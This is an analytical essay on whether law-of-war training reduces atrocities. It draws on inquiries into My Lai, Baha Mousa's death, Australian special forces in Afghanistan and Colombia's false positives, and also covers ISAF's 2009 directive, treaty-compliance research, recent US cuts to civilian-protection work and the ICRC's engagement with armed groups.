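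Company B's behaviour also changed too quickly for training to explain. On 16 March it reported killing 38 enemy fighters, and Peers was certain that the dead included women and children. On 18 March the same company gathered about 1,000 villagers without burning anything, and a medical team treated them. Early the next morning a mortar attack killed two of the company's men. Within hours, an American at its position was interrogating detainees with electric shocks from a field telephone. These were soldiers with the same training throughout, whose orders, losses and mood changed over the four days of the operation.

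Some Americans at My Lai refused to take part. Warrant Officer Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between advancing soldiers and a bunker full of civilians, told his crew to cover him with machine guns, and had another helicopter fly the civilians to safety. Nothing in the inquiry suggests he was better trained in the Geneva Conventions than the soldiers on the ground. But he belonged to an aviation unit, so he didn't answer to Medina, and he could see from the air what was happening across the hamlet.

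### What the US Army changed

The Army's revised training regulation of May 1970 required at least two hours of formal instruction in the law of war, for recruits and in officer courses, and told units to build the subject into tactical training where possible. A new lesson plan, *ASubjScd 27-1* (1970), paired a legal officer with a commander who had seen combat, to show that the law was compatible with the realities of war. According to Schopper, the lessons gave examples of illegal orders, stressed the duty to refuse them and ended with a test. The Army also made three half-hour films in which soldiers faced suspect orders and had to decide what to do.

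The Defense Department followed with a wider programme in November 1974, according to its *DoD Law of War Program* (1979). The law professor Rachel VanLandingham considers the programme more than symbolic because it connected training with reporting and investigation and made particular offices responsible for each.

These reforms addressed most of the gaps that Peers had found. Schopper still thought the subject was too important to teach only in the classroom. He wanted the Army to include civilians and prisoners in field exercises, with umpires who would criticise violations afterwards. West Germany had published a book of such scenarios in 1963, and he doubted that American commanders had the time or expertise to write their own.

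It is hard to say how much the reforms achieved. In *The Twenty-Fifth Anniversary of My Lai*, the Army lawyers Addicott and Hudson (1992) gave the reforms most of the credit for what they considered a commendable American record in Grenada, Panama and Kuwait. But those campaigns were short (the ground war in Kuwait took 100 hours), and the Army had also stopped using conscripts. The killings at Haditha and the beatings that soldiers in Iraq admitted to in surveys came after three decades of the reformed programme.

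Counting allegations doesn't settle the matter either. The Army had about 50 alleged war crimes on file from before the case became public, and had added over 200 more by 1973. Publicity, and perhaps the new emphasis on reporting, probably exposed more cases, since conduct is unlikely to have become four times worse while American troops were leaving Vietnam.

The trials and the public response to them also gave recruits some reason to doubt what they heard in class, that the Army punishes war crimes. A military jury acquitted Medina after an hour, and Lieutenant William Calley, a platoon leader, was the only man convicted of the killings. The White House received over 100,000 telegrams supporting Calley.

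### The death of Baha Mousa

British soldiers sent to Iraq had not been specifically taught that hooding and stress positions were banned. In September 2003, soldiers in Basra detained Baha Mousa, a 26-year-old hotel receptionist. They hooded him, forced him into stress positions and beat him, and he died after about 36 hours with 93 injuries.

In 1972 the British government banned hooding and stress positions as aids to interrogation, after soldiers had used them in Northern Ireland. Sir William Gage, a retired judge who led the public inquiry into Mousa's death, reported in 2011 that the armed forces had largely forgotten the ban. When the Iraq war began, no generally available interrogation doctrine set out the ban, and courses for the people who questioned prisoners did not teach it clearly. Gage called this a corporate failure by the Ministry of Defence.

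Of the four cases, this one gives the most support for better teaching. A soldier who has seen hoods used in exercises on surviving capture could easily think he may use them on prisoners, and a clear lesson would correct him. But soldiers don't need a course to know that they mustn't beat a bound man to death. Several soldiers took part in the violence, others knew about it, and Gage criticised those who failed to stop or report it. One corporal pleaded guilty to inhumane treatment and went to prison for a year, but the court martial convicted nobody of killing Mousa.

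The ban may also have faded because nobody checked whether it was still being taught. Elizabeth Stubbins Bates (2018), in *Solving the Conundrum between Military Training, Prevention and Compliance*, studied the British Army's law-of-war training through this case and several others. She found that officials repeatedly gave assurances that training was taking place or that reforms were complete, and then more violations came to light. Outsiders had little way to check these assurances. She distinguishes recommendations the ministry called "addressed" from those it had actually implemented.

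Bates also notes that some people in and around the British forces described them as under "legal siege" from courts and claimants, which could undermine the lessons. Soldiers who hear this from people they respect may come to see the law as a threat rather than as part of their profession. Bates can't show how much this talk affected conduct, because she had no comparable army without it. She judges that the latest reforms finally provide comprehensive instruction but only begin to connect it with preventing violations.

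Another of her cases shows that knowing the law does not always prevent abuse. In 2011 Alexander Blackman, a Royal Marine sergeant in Afghanistan, shot a badly wounded Taliban prisoner. A helmet camera recorded him telling his comrades to keep quiet because he had just broken the Geneva Convention. A court martial convicted him of murder. Appeal judges reduced the conviction to manslaughter in 2017 because of his mental state, but the recording shows that he knew the law despite the stress of the tour.

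### Australian special forces in Afghanistan

Australia's special forces knew the rules. In 2016 the head of the Army asked for an inquiry into rumours that some of them had committed war crimes in Afghanistan. Paul Brereton, a judge and Army Reserve general, led it for more than four years, and his team interviewed 423 witnesses. The *Afghanistan Inquiry Report* (2020), published by the Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force, sets out credible information that soldiers unlawfully killed 39 people in 23 incidents and cruelly treated two others. It implicates 25 current or former members of the forces. Most of the dead were prisoners, and Brereton attributed none of the killings to a disputable decision in the heat of battle.

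"Credible information" means something like reasonable grounds for suspicion. Brereton did not find any individual guilty, or even probably guilty, of a crime. But he generally required eyewitnesses, corroboration or strong circumstantial evidence. After detailed examination, he found the allegations in 28 other incidents unsubstantiated.

He reported that Australian troops were "extensively trained" in the relevant law, and that no witness claimed to have misunderstood it. Everyone knew they must not kill a prisoner or a non-combatant. This testimony deserves more weight than the usual official statement about training, because anyone under suspicion could have used ignorance as an excuse.

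The killings centred on patrols, small teams led by a corporal or sergeant. In a practice called "blooding", a patrol commander would take a prisoner after his men had secured a compound, then order a junior soldier to make his first kill by shooting the prisoner. The patrol would put a "throwdown" beside the body, typically a pistol, radio or grenade they had brought with them, so that photographs would show an armed enemy. They would then agree on a cover story.

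Brereton gives several reasons why the junior soldiers obeyed. They had worked extremely hard to enter the Special Air Service Regiment (SAS), and a patrol commander, whom they saw as a "demigod", could end their careers there. They dreaded being known as a "lemon", someone who didn't do what the patrol expected. They were also far from home, among people who treated whatever happened outside the base as private. Some would have thought themselves incapable of murder, and Brereton believes at least some have struggled with what they did ever since.

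The officers above them saw very little, because troop commanders usually watched from a distance, for sound tactical reasons. These commanders were always on their first tour with the task group, and the senior soldiers who had helped select and train them still dominated them. Commanders who tried to regain control were ostracised, and their superiors often did not support them. Headquarters staff tended to dismiss Afghan complaints as enemy propaganda or attempts to get compensation, and thought it disloyal to question men who were risking their lives.

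Knowledge of the rules even helped patrols hide what they had done. Reports routinely used stock phrases to show that a killing complied with the rules of engagement, and soldiers learned which details headquarters wanted. Legal officers contributed to this, usually by explaining what a report needed to contain, though Brereton does not suggest that they meant to mislead anyone. A lawyer who sees only the patrol's account can do little to restrain the patrol, which makes the survey result that officers listen when a lawyer calls an attack illegal less encouraging. The ICRC's *Australia/Afghanistan, Inquiry into the Conduct of Australian Defence Forces*, a teaching case based on the report, asks students to consider the role of legal advisers.

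The soldiers understood the harder rules less well. Patrols interpreted broadly when a man running from a compound counted as taking part in the fighting, and so as a lawful target. Better instruction might have narrowed that interpretation, although Brereton thought the interpretation also made soldiers feel they could act with impunity.

Brereton found a consistent pattern of misconduct in at least two SAS squadrons but not in the 2nd Commando Regiment, which supplied troops to the same task group. He attributed the difference to the commandos' officers, who had kept practical control of operations, but admitted that he might have had less success getting commandos to talk. If his explanation is right, officers' control over sergeants mattered more than any difference in legal knowledge.

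He therefore thought that official helmet cameras might do more than any other single measure to ensure lawful conduct. They would give people outside the patrol a record that its commander hadn't written. Soldiers' private cameras had already exposed at least one apparent murder.

Prosecutions have been slow. Brereton recommended that police investigate 19 people, and the first charge of murder as a war crime came in March 2023, over a killing in 2012. In a separate civil defamation case that year, a judge found on the balance of probabilities that Ben Roberts-Smith, a former SAS corporal with the Victoria Cross, had been involved in the murder of four Afghans. A criminal conviction requires a higher standard of proof. Roberts-Smith denied involvement and lost his appeal in 2025.

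Britain has been slower still. Its government set up an inquiry in December 2022 into alleged killings by the British SAS in Afghanistan between 2010 and 2013, and into how the authorities responded. Lawyers for the families count at least 80 suspicious deaths in more than 30 detention operations, according to the Afghanistan Analysts Network (2025). The inquiry can decide whether the evidence is credible, but it can't convict anyone.

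### Colombia's false positives

In Colombia, soldiers murdered civilians because the army rewarded them for dead guerrillas. During the 2000s the government was fighting the FARC and other rebel groups, and commanders judged units largely by the number of enemies they killed. Successful soldiers could earn leave, medals, money or promotion. Some units met the demand by luring poor young men away with promises of work, shooting them, dressing them as guerrillas and planting weapons on them. Colombians call the thousands of victims "false positives".

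The army taught human rights and the law of war throughout this period. As in Australia, the staging suggests that the killers knew the rule, since they would otherwise have had no reason to disguise the dead.

In *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (2020), the economist Daron Acemoglu and four colleagues tested whether the rewards drove the murders. They reasoned that colonels, who were still competing for promotion to general, had more to gain from a high count than generals did. If the rewards were responsible, then after the government strengthened them, false positives should have risen most where colonels commanded more of the local brigades. They found this pattern, and the rise was larger where local courts were weak and a false report was less likely to lead to trouble. They found no sign that the policy had improved security in those places.

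This study gives better evidence about causes than an inquiry usually can, because it compares places with many murders and places with few. But the army did not assign colonels at random, so they may have gone to areas that were becoming more violent for other reasons. The study also didn't measure legal training, so it can't show whether well-taught units resisted the pressure better. It does show that a commander's career prospects could help predict where soldiers would murder civilians.

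Evidence on commanders with American training is much weaker. In 2014 the Fellowship of Reconciliation, a peace group, looked at Colombians who had studied or taught at the US Army's school for Latin American forces in the early 2000s. Of the 25 for whom it found later information, about half had faced serious criminal charges or commanded units accused of several unlawful killings. But officers in trouble leave more of a public record than other officers, and the Colombian army tended to send people it was already preparing for command. The figure is a good reason to doubt that such courses were enough to prevent abuse, but it isn't evidence that they caused it.

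The killings fell sharply after 2008. By then the government had begun to value captures and desertions above deaths, and a public scandal had led it to dismiss 27 soldiers, including three generals. The effect of the new incentives can't be separated from the effect of the fear of punishment, but the killings fell without the army first finding a new way to teach the Geneva Conventions.

Body counts mattered in other cases too. Brereton thought some patrol commanders wanted a higher count of enemy killed than other patrols had. Barker's task force reported 128 enemy dead on the day of My Lai, which made the operation appear to be the brigade's most successful ever. Company B reported 39 enemy killed over the whole operation without capturing any weapons. Peers thought this should have prompted questions from headquarters, but apparently nobody asked any.

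### How soldiers excuse what they know is wrong

Psychologists call it moral disengagement when people keep their moral standards but stop applying them to what they are doing. A soldier who knows the law of war may still tell himself that the victim is hardly human, that whoever gave the order is responsible, or that the killing prevents something worse.

All of these excuses could have played a part in the four cases, though the evidence is better for some than for others. The evidence for dehumanisation is mixed. Men in Company C commonly used racial slurs for the Vietnamese, but Peers did not think the slurs reflected a widespread belief that the Vietnamese were subhuman, and he noted that some of the men were fond of Vietnamese people. The evidence is clearer that soldiers relied on their orders, which had described everyone in the village as the enemy. In the Australian case, Brereton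 suspected that patrol commanders wanted to clear the battlefield of men they believed to be insurgents, regardless of the law on prisoners.

Excuses can also grow gradually. Australian soldiers probably first carried "throwdowns", weapons to plant on bodies, to avoid awkward questions when a man they had shot lawfully turned out to be unarmed. This was dishonest, but it concealed no murder. Once patrols were used to planting weapons and officers to ignoring it, soldiers could use the same weapons to cover up an execution. Trainers who first discuss false reports in a lesson on war crimes have probably waited too long.

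Bates, reviewing research from several disciplines, concludes that moral disengagement, military culture and the way soldiers talk about the law and the enemy may cause more violations than ignorance does. These four cases fit her view, but they are a biased sample. Governments order long inquiries into the murder of prisoners and children, which almost any soldier would know is forbidden, but seldom into an officer's misunderstanding of the precautions an airstrike requires. Famous scandals therefore probably include too few violations caused by ignorance, and My Lai and Afghanistan are weak evidence that teaching the difficult rules is pointless.

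Loyalty to a small group is harder to train away, because armies depend on it. Soldiers risk their lives for one another partly because they can't bear to let the group down, and the same feeling can stop them from refusing an order or reporting a friend. Brereton warned that the trust and loyalty behind the Australian cover-up were valuable in themselves.

Armies can at least make it easier to report a crime without going through the people who committed it. In 1968, American directives told soldiers to report war crimes to their commanding officer but did not make clear what to do if he had taken part. Thompson reported what he had seen, but officers at each level weakened his complaint as they passed it up. Several other men told their commanders, which was all the rules required. Peers believed that if they had done more, the massacre would probably have been exposed promptly. Instead,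 the public did not learn of it for more than a year.

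## What else has reduced harm to civilians?

Orders from the top can change how an army fights faster than training does. In 2009 the NATO-led force in Afghanistan roughly halved the number of civilians it killed or wounded per combat incident, too quickly for new training to explain the drop. Lawyers and formal damage estimates can also stop or change an attack before it begins, and governments sometimes follow the rules because they expect the enemy to follow them too. But most of these restraints last only as long as someone in authority wants them, and the United States has dismantled several since 2025.

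### NATO's orders in Afghanistan

The NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), which supported the Afghan government against the Taliban, caused 39% of civilian casualties in 2008, according to a report that Reid, formerly of Human Rights Watch, co-wrote. Air strikes were especially deadly. Over six months, United Nations monitors recorded 40 strikes that killed 200 civilians, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Holding Fire Over Afghanistan*. Taliban bombs and suicide attacks killed 400 in the same period.

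The American general Stanley McChrystal took command of ISAF in June 2009 and issued a revised tactical directive on 2 July. A tactical directive is a commander's standing order on how troops may use particular kinds of force, in this case mainly bombs, artillery and mortars. Most of the directive is secret, but in the published passages McChrystal told leaders to "scrutinize and limit" close air support (fire from aircraft to help troops on the ground) against homes and other places where civilians were likely to be. He acknowledged that this would put his troops at some risk.

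His reasons were mainly strategic. The U.S. Air Force's *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians* records his warning against "winning tactical victories, but suffering strategic defeats" by alienating the population. There was some evidence for this view. *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* (Felter and Shapiro, 2017) summarises research on Iraq, where a typical incident of coalition forces harming civilians led to about two extra insurgent attacks in the district over the next two weeks. Residents also gave the coalition fewer tips. A 2010 study by an ISAF advisory team found that attacks in Afghanistan stayed higher for fourteen weeks after ISAF killed civilians. Even an officer who cared little for the law could therefore see a reason to avoid harming civilians.

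The directive also required more than the law did. Felter and Shapiro believe that ISAF units had mostly taken great care over distinction and proportionality before 2009, but that the legal minimum didn't protect civilians enough in a war that depended on public support. Even perfect teaching of the law of war would therefore not have protected civilians as much as McChrystal wanted.

ISAF also began to keep better records of civilian harm. A tracking cell logged incidents, and in 2011 it became the Civilian Casualty Mitigation Team. *Recounting the Dead*, an analysis of casualties that ISAF caused, explains that the team passed lessons from these incidents into pre-deployment training. Troops could then learn from recent mistakes in the country where they were about to fight, which a general course on the Geneva Conventions wouldn't cover.

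### What the casualty figures show

In the year after McChrystal's orders, civilian casualties attributed to American, NATO and Afghan government forces fell by 28%, and civilian deaths from air attacks fell by more than a third. Those totals don't account for changes in the amount of fighting, so Felter and Shapiro also divided the casualties by the number of combat incidents, using ISAF records from January 2009 to January 2010. ISAF killed or wounded about four civilians per hundred incidents before the directive and about two afterwards. Insurgents killed or wounded about fifteen per hundred throughout that period.

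However, the drop began in late May, more than a month before the directive and before McChrystal had taken command. Felter and Shapiro date it to when ISAF's commander began to stress that civilian casualties threatened the mission. This is plausible because in early May the Defense Secretary, Robert Gates, had asked McChrystal's predecessor to resign, and he had said publicly that civilian casualties were doing "enormous harm". Officers would have noticed this pressure before they received the directive. If so, the drop was due more to commanders' evident concern about civilian casualties than to the directive's wording.

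Chance may also have contributed. A single air strike can kill dozens of people, so one or two such strikes in the spring would raise the early average, and the figures would then improve even if nobody changed anything. Gates acted because casualties had been unusually high, which makes some return to normal more likely.

Another possible explanation is that the incidents changed. More patrols could have led to more brief exchanges of fire that endangered nobody nearby, which would lower casualties per incident even if soldiers took no more care. The steady insurgent rate is some evidence against this, because smaller clashes should have lowered it too. But insurgents killed many of their victims with bombs, so their rate could have stayed steady even if clashes became smaller.

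The records have weaknesses. ISAF was counting casualties it had caused, at a time when causing them had become bad for an officer's career. Felter, a retired colonel, had led the ISAF team that helped explain the policy to the troops, so he was not a detached observer.

ISAF's chief spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (2009) in August that the use of close air support, once part of about 30% to 40% of major clashes, had fallen significantly. Fewer strikes on houses would mean fewer dead residents. Pressure from commanders, including the directive, therefore probably reduced the harm ISAF caused, though by less than the halved rate suggests.

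It is harder to say whether Afghans were safer overall. Civilian deaths from all causes rose dramatically during the year, mostly at the hands of the Taliban. Felter and Shapiro think the restrictions probably contributed to the rise, because they protected Taliban fighters as well as civilians. Anyone who counted only the people ISAF killed would miss this effect.

### Why many soldiers disliked the directive

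In one incident, Army Rangers came under fire from a two-storey compound and one of them was seriously wounded. Their own weapons couldn't get through the walls. They asked for a missile from a helicopter overhead, but headquarters refused and told them to withdraw. In terms of Bell's trilemma, headquarters protected whoever else was in the building by giving up the mission, after the platoon had already suffered a casualty. A company commander from the same battalion said such missions were the hardest to explain to his men.

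Soldiers obeyed anyway, though not always because they agreed. Another Ranger commander said that his men understood the directive's importance but feared that a mistake would get their whole task force shut down. McChrystal found that the troops who "get it" were those who had spent a long time among Afghans. One British general proposed a medal for restraint, but the idea got little support. Armies still mostly gave medals for aggression, though nobody was being promoted for civilian deaths, as had happened in Colombia.

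General David Petraeus replaced McChrystal in July 2010 and revised the directive. He kept the emphasis on avoiding civilian deaths but treated protecting troops as equally important. He also barred subordinate commanders from adding restrictions without his approval, according to extracts published by CENTCOM, the American command for the region. He apparently worried that lower-ranking officers had been making the directive stricter to stay out of trouble.

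Orders of this kind work best on force that headquarters can see. Troops have to request an air strike by radio, and someone can refuse, but a soldier can shoot a prisoner without asking anyone. One of the killings that Australian prosecutors later charged as murder took place in Afghanistan in 2012, three years after McChrystal's directive.

### How a planned strike gets approved

Suppose intelligence officers believe that an insurgent commander is sleeping in a compound in a small town. In the American system, a planned strike on the compound would go roughly as follows:

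1. **Identification.** Intelligence staff set out who is in the compound and how they know. The legal adviser asks whether that evidence makes the man a lawful target, and whether the building or its neighbours have special protection.
2. **Collateral damage estimation.** Trained analysts estimate the risk to civilians and civilian property. They first check whether anything civilian lies within reach of the weapon's effects. If so, they work through smaller or more accurate weapons, then different fuses, angles of attack and types of building. They can stop as soon as they find an option with low risk.
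3. **Casualty estimate.** If no option removes the risk, the analysts estimate how many civilians the strike would probably kill or injure, using typical numbers of people for that kind of building by day or night.
4. **Approval.** Rules of engagement set the number of expected civilian casualties that each level of command may accept. A higher estimate sends the decision to a more senior officer. The legal adviser gives an opinion on proportionality and precautions, but the commander decides.
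5. **Final check.** The crew and the headquarters watch for changes, such as a family arriving, and call off the attack if necessary.

The estimate can't determine whether a strike is lawful, because a strike can fall below the limit and still be disproportionate if the target has little military value. The method also accounts poorly for passers-by.

Mistaken identity is a more serious weakness, because every step after the first depends on the intelligence being right. If the man in the compound is really a schoolteacher, the analysts may correctly estimate that a small bomb will kill only him, and the procedure will allow the killing of a civilian.

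There is also much less time for the formal procedure when troops under fire ask for help. McChrystal's restrictions on close air support therefore covered the strikes that this procedure constrained least. A platoon leader can't run a casualty model in a firefight, but he can follow an order not to bomb a house unless his men have no other way out.

### When commanders listen to lawyers

The legal adviser has no veto in this procedure, so much depends on whether the commander listens. Dickinson (2009), an American law professor, used interviews to study how military lawyers working among troops can help produce lawful decisions. She concludes that these lawyers are more likely to succeed in organisations with certain features, and that researchers should pay more attention to the links between structure, culture and compliance.

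The evidence from Australia suggests some features that might make a legal adviser useful. Officers in Bell's experiment heeded a lawyer's objection, but the lawyers in Brereton's inquiry knew only what patrols told them. A useful adviser therefore needs some information from outside the group that wants to attack. He also needs to be present before the decision and to have a career that doesn't depend entirely on pleasing the commander he advises.

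The effect of lawyers is difficult to measure. A strike that a lawyer prevented leaves no casualties to count, and commanders who welcome legal advice may already be more careful. Interviews with lawyers can show how advice works, but lawyers may overestimate their influence.

Training helps officers make use of legal advisers. An officer who has studied proportionality will know which facts to bring to the adviser. Without that training, the officer may not realise there is a legal question to ask.

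### Do treaties restrain governments?

Training lieutenants can't prevent some of the worst harm to civilians, because it comes from government policy, such as a decision to bomb cities. In *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), the political scientist James Morrow describes governments' uneven record of keeping the laws of war they have accepted. Armies have generally followed the treaties on chemical weapons, limits on targeting civilians have generally failed, and the rules on prisoners have worked in some wars but not in others.

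Morrow explains this with game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do. No court or police force can reliably punish a state in the middle of a war, so the warring sides need their own reasons to follow the rules. They have them if following the rules is an equilibrium, meaning that no side wants to stop while the others continue. For example, if two armies each hold thousands of the other's soldiers, each has reason to feed its prisoners as long as it expects the other to do the same. A treaty helps by making clear what both sides have promised, but a side will break its promise if it gains more by doing so.

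*When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow 2007), a statistical study, finds that reciprocity is stronger when both enemies have ratified the relevant treaty. Democracies are more likely to comply if they have ratified, but ratification makes no difference to how other governments behave. Compliance is lower on issues where individual soldiers have more scope to break the rules, which gives training and discipline a clear role. Two governments may both want prisoners treated well, but that won't happen if their infantry shoot men who are trying to surrender.

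Morrow's 2014 book covers wars between states from 1899 to 1991 and scores each country's conduct towards each enemy on nine subjects. In *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of the book, Chilton picks out Germany's treatment of prisoners in the Second World War as the clearest illustration. About 4% of captured soldiers from the Western powers died in German camps, against 57% of captured Soviet soldiers. The Western powers had ratified the prisoner treaties, but the Soviet Union had not.

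This enormous contrast is a poor test of the theory because the Nazi government regarded Slavs as racially inferior and fought in the east to destroy or enslave them. It might have starved Soviet prisoners whatever treaties the Soviet Union had signed. Morrow's argument depends more on the pattern across many wars than on this example.

Reciprocity can also make things worse. Morrow finds that when restraint breaks down between two states that have both ratified a treaty, they are more likely to answer violations with violations. Individuals then suffer for what their governments did. In August 1945, hours after Japan's emperor had announced the surrender, officers at Fukuoka beheaded seventeen captured American airmen under a wartime law that treated air raids on Japan as crimes. One of the officers later testified that the law was meant to deter further raids, but the raids had already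 ended.

*Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2011) examined all wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that parties to the Hague or Geneva Conventions deliberately killed fewer civilians than other states did. This was also true of democracies that had joined, and of wars in which both sides had joined the treaty.

The two sets of findings conflict less than they first appear to. Morrow measured compliance on many subjects, including chemical weapons and prisoners, and he too found that the protection of civilians usually failed. A government can protect its captured soldiers by threatening to mistreat enemy prisoners, but it has less to threaten in defense of its civilians if it can't reach the enemy's cities. The negative result is also more striking because states that already intended to spare civilians were presumably more willing to sign, which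 should have made the treaties look effective even if they did nothing.

Neither study settles what treaties do today. Nearly every state has now ratified the Geneva Conventions, so an enemy can no longer learn much from a state's ratification, and most recent wars have been civil wars, which both studies leave out. Reciprocity can't explain why ISAF reduced the harm it caused in Afghanistan, because the Taliban were killing far more civilians than ISAF was at the time. A possible explanation is McChrystal's belief that restraint would help him win.

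Military instructors have good reason to teach that the rules don't depend on reciprocity, since a soldier must spare prisoners whatever the enemy does. If Morrow is right, governments hold themselves to a weaker standard, because their own compliance depends on the enemy's.

### How the United States dismantled its protections

In 2022 the Pentagon turned some of the lessons of earlier wars into a permanent programme, Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response, which called for deeper planning before an attack, including live mapping of where civilians were. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, months before the war with Iran, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). More than a dozen current and former national security personnel told Allam about a wider shift, which included lowering the level of approval needed for lethal force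 and widening the categories of targets. When approval moves down the chain of command, fewer senior people have to review the casualty estimate and sign off on it.

*Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ended the Pentagon's civilian-protection programme against military advice. In July 2026 members of Congress accused him of having "defunded, impeded" the work and warned that he might be breaking the law, according to *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say* (Rose, 2026). Some of the work apparently continued in a reduced form. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had cut key staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up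 the work. By late August the criticism had made it possible to restore part of the programme.

Military lawyers, known as JAG officers after the Judge Advocate General's Corps, have also had less time for military work such as advising on targets. Ioanes (2026) reports in *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges* that the administration used roughly 600 of them as immigration judges and special federal prosecutors. The Senate measure she describes would require an investigation. Novelly (2026) reports in *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs* that Republican lawmakers had already removed a provision that would have limited such transfers.

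Several senior lawyers have left. In July 2026 Brigadier General Eric Widmar, legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced that he would retire nearly a year before the end of his term. He gave personal reasons. *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected* (Rutledge, 2026) places his departure among a series of exits by top military leaders and lawyers. One early retirement proves little about pressure on legal advice, but a series of them could make the remaining lawyers more cautious about telling a commander no.

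The Pentagon has acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, a count that leaves out its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Rose and Allam put the number of non-combatants killed since the cuts in the hundreds. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the toll. They may well be right, but the United States was also fighting a new war, so we can't tell from the total how much of the harm resulted from the cuts. Casualties per strike before and after the cuts would be better evidence. Scrapping a records database makes that comparison harder and could cause the official count to understate the real toll.

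The administration could make all of these changes without altering any law-of-war lessons. An officer who learned about precautions in 2023 still knows what they are and probably will for the rest of his career, which is an advantage of training over an office that a minister can close. But he may now have to apply them with less information about who lives near the target and without a lawyer to ask.

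Laws passed by a parliament should be harder to undo than a general's directive or a Pentagon programme, but someone has to enforce them. Agreements with allies can also keep a practice going, since one government can leave without ending it for the rest. In September 2026 a multinational group on protecting civilians met at NATO headquarters without a delegation from the United States, which had co-founded the effort (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

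## What has the Red Cross's work with armies and armed groups achieved?

A government can close its own civilian-protection office but not the ICRC, which talks to armies whoever is in power and to rebels whom most governments refuse to meet. There is some evidence that this work makes fighters readier to accept the law of war in principle, but the ICRC's own research found no direct effect on their readiness to apply it. The confidentiality that gives ICRC staff access to these groups also makes it hard for anyone else to check what they achieve.

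### How the ICRC works with those who fight

The ICRC's field representatives, called delegates, raise most complaints in private. If villagers tell a delegate that soldiers at a checkpoint are beating young men, the delegate takes the complaint to the local commander and, if the beatings continue, to the commander's superiors, but not to the press. In exchange, the ICRC hopes for frank answers and continued access to prisoners and civilians. It reserves the right to speak out when violations are serious and repeated, private appeals have failed, and publicity would help the victims.

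Besides handling complaints, the ICRC runs courses for officers, advises governments on military manuals and national laws, and takes part in some military exercises. It also holds seminars throughout the Muslim world on what the law of war and Islamic law have in common, since many Muslim soldiers feel more bound by Islamic law.

The Geneva Conventions allow the ICRC to offer its services to both sides in a civil war without changing either side's legal status, so a government can tolerate the ICRC meeting rebels without recognising them. Delegates encourage rebel leaders to adopt codes of conduct and point out where their fighters break the group's own rules. Terry and McQuinn recommend bringing evidence of how a group's violence has changed. In Nigeria, a delegate could show that Boko Haram attacked only military targets in 2009 but was increasingly attacking other people by 2016.

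None of this is possible unless the fighters agree to talk. Terry and McQuinn surveyed ICRC staff who deal with armed groups about what makes those groups accept the organisation. Trust in the ICRC's principles and methods accounted for 51% of the answers, and the group's own interests, such as gaining medical supplies or legitimacy, for 21%. These are the staff's impressions, and rebel commanders might have given more weight to the medical supplies. Some governments have also criminalised contact with certain armed groups, which Terry and McQuinn consider counterproductive.

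### From lectures to orders

For decades the ICRC concentrated on dissemination, which means making the law known. It moved away from this after *The Roots of Behaviour in War* (Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard, 2004), a study by a social psychologist and a delegate on its staff. They drew on the ICRC's 1999 survey of people in war zones and questioned about a hundred fighters and former fighters in each of Bosnia-Herzegovina, Colombia, Georgia and the Republic of the Congo.

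In every country studied, people broadly agreed that war has limits and that fighters should spare civilians, but they disagreed about specific cases, such as whether fighters may attack civilians who are helping the enemy. The ICRC's activities seemed to make fighters more likely to acknowledge the rules, but had no direct effect on whether they said they would apply them. Nobody observed the fighters in battle, so the study that led the ICRC to stop relying on lectures measured attitudes and intentions, not conduct.

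Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard thought the lectures had some use. Fighters who knew the law seemed less likely to be drawn into a cycle of revenge. But some who had already found excuses for their conduct used their legal knowledge in bad faith to justify it, much as Australian patrols later did in their reports. Fighters who personally trusted the ICRC were more in favour of applying the rules. Good working relationships with the ICRC may have changed their minds, or fighters who already favoured the rules may have found it easier to trust.

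According to the study, fighters who know the law still break it because they conform to their group, defer to authority and find justifications for what they do. Violations seldom required an order from a commander. They seemed to happen more often because nobody had specifically forbidden them, or because superiors had hinted that they wouldn't mind. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard therefore wanted armies to rely on training, strict orders and punishment, including punishment for minor offences before they led to serious ones.

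The ICRC calls this integration. Under dissemination, a lawyer explains in a classroom that soldiers must treat prisoners humanely, while integration also builds that rule into orders, training and discipline. An attack order specifies who will guard prisoners and where the trucks and water will come from. The unit practises with actors who surrender at an inconvenient moment, and a sergeant who ignores a soldier slapping a prisoner is held accountable. The army doesn't have to persuade every private, as long as the people giving the orders mean for them to be followed.

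Integration fits My Lai and NATO's campaign in Afghanistan, where orders seem to have mattered more than lessons. It fits the Australian killings less well, because patrol commanders had more influence over their men than the officers did. Integration also depends on written rules and a chain of command, which most armed groups don't have.

### Should soldiers learn the law or the values behind it?

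Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard also advised the ICRC to present the law of war as a legal and political matter, not a moral one. They thought it a mistake to treat a combatant as morally autonomous. Someone who believes his people are the real victims can persuade himself that killing a prisoner is just, but the law clearly forbids it whatever he believes.

The ICRC's next major study, in 2018, came to a different view. Terry and McQuinn recall in *Behind the scenes* that the ICRC invited research proposals and chose four of the more than fifty it received. The resulting studies covered two state armies and six armed groups. The studies' main new idea was socialization, which can lead soldiers to adopt a rule more or less fully. A soldier may follow a rule because he fears punishment, because his unit expects it, or because he has come to think it right. Terry and McQuinn argue that restraint lasts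 longest when it has become part of a soldier's identity, so that he refuses to kill a prisoner because "it is not who we are".

They therefore recommend teaching the law together with the values behind it, preferably values that soldiers already hold. They also reject the claim that combatants aren't morally autonomous, on the grounds that courts don't accept "I was only following orders" as a defence. Soldiers also need values to apply the law, because a commander who has memorised the rule of proportionality still needs some idea of how much a civilian's life matters.

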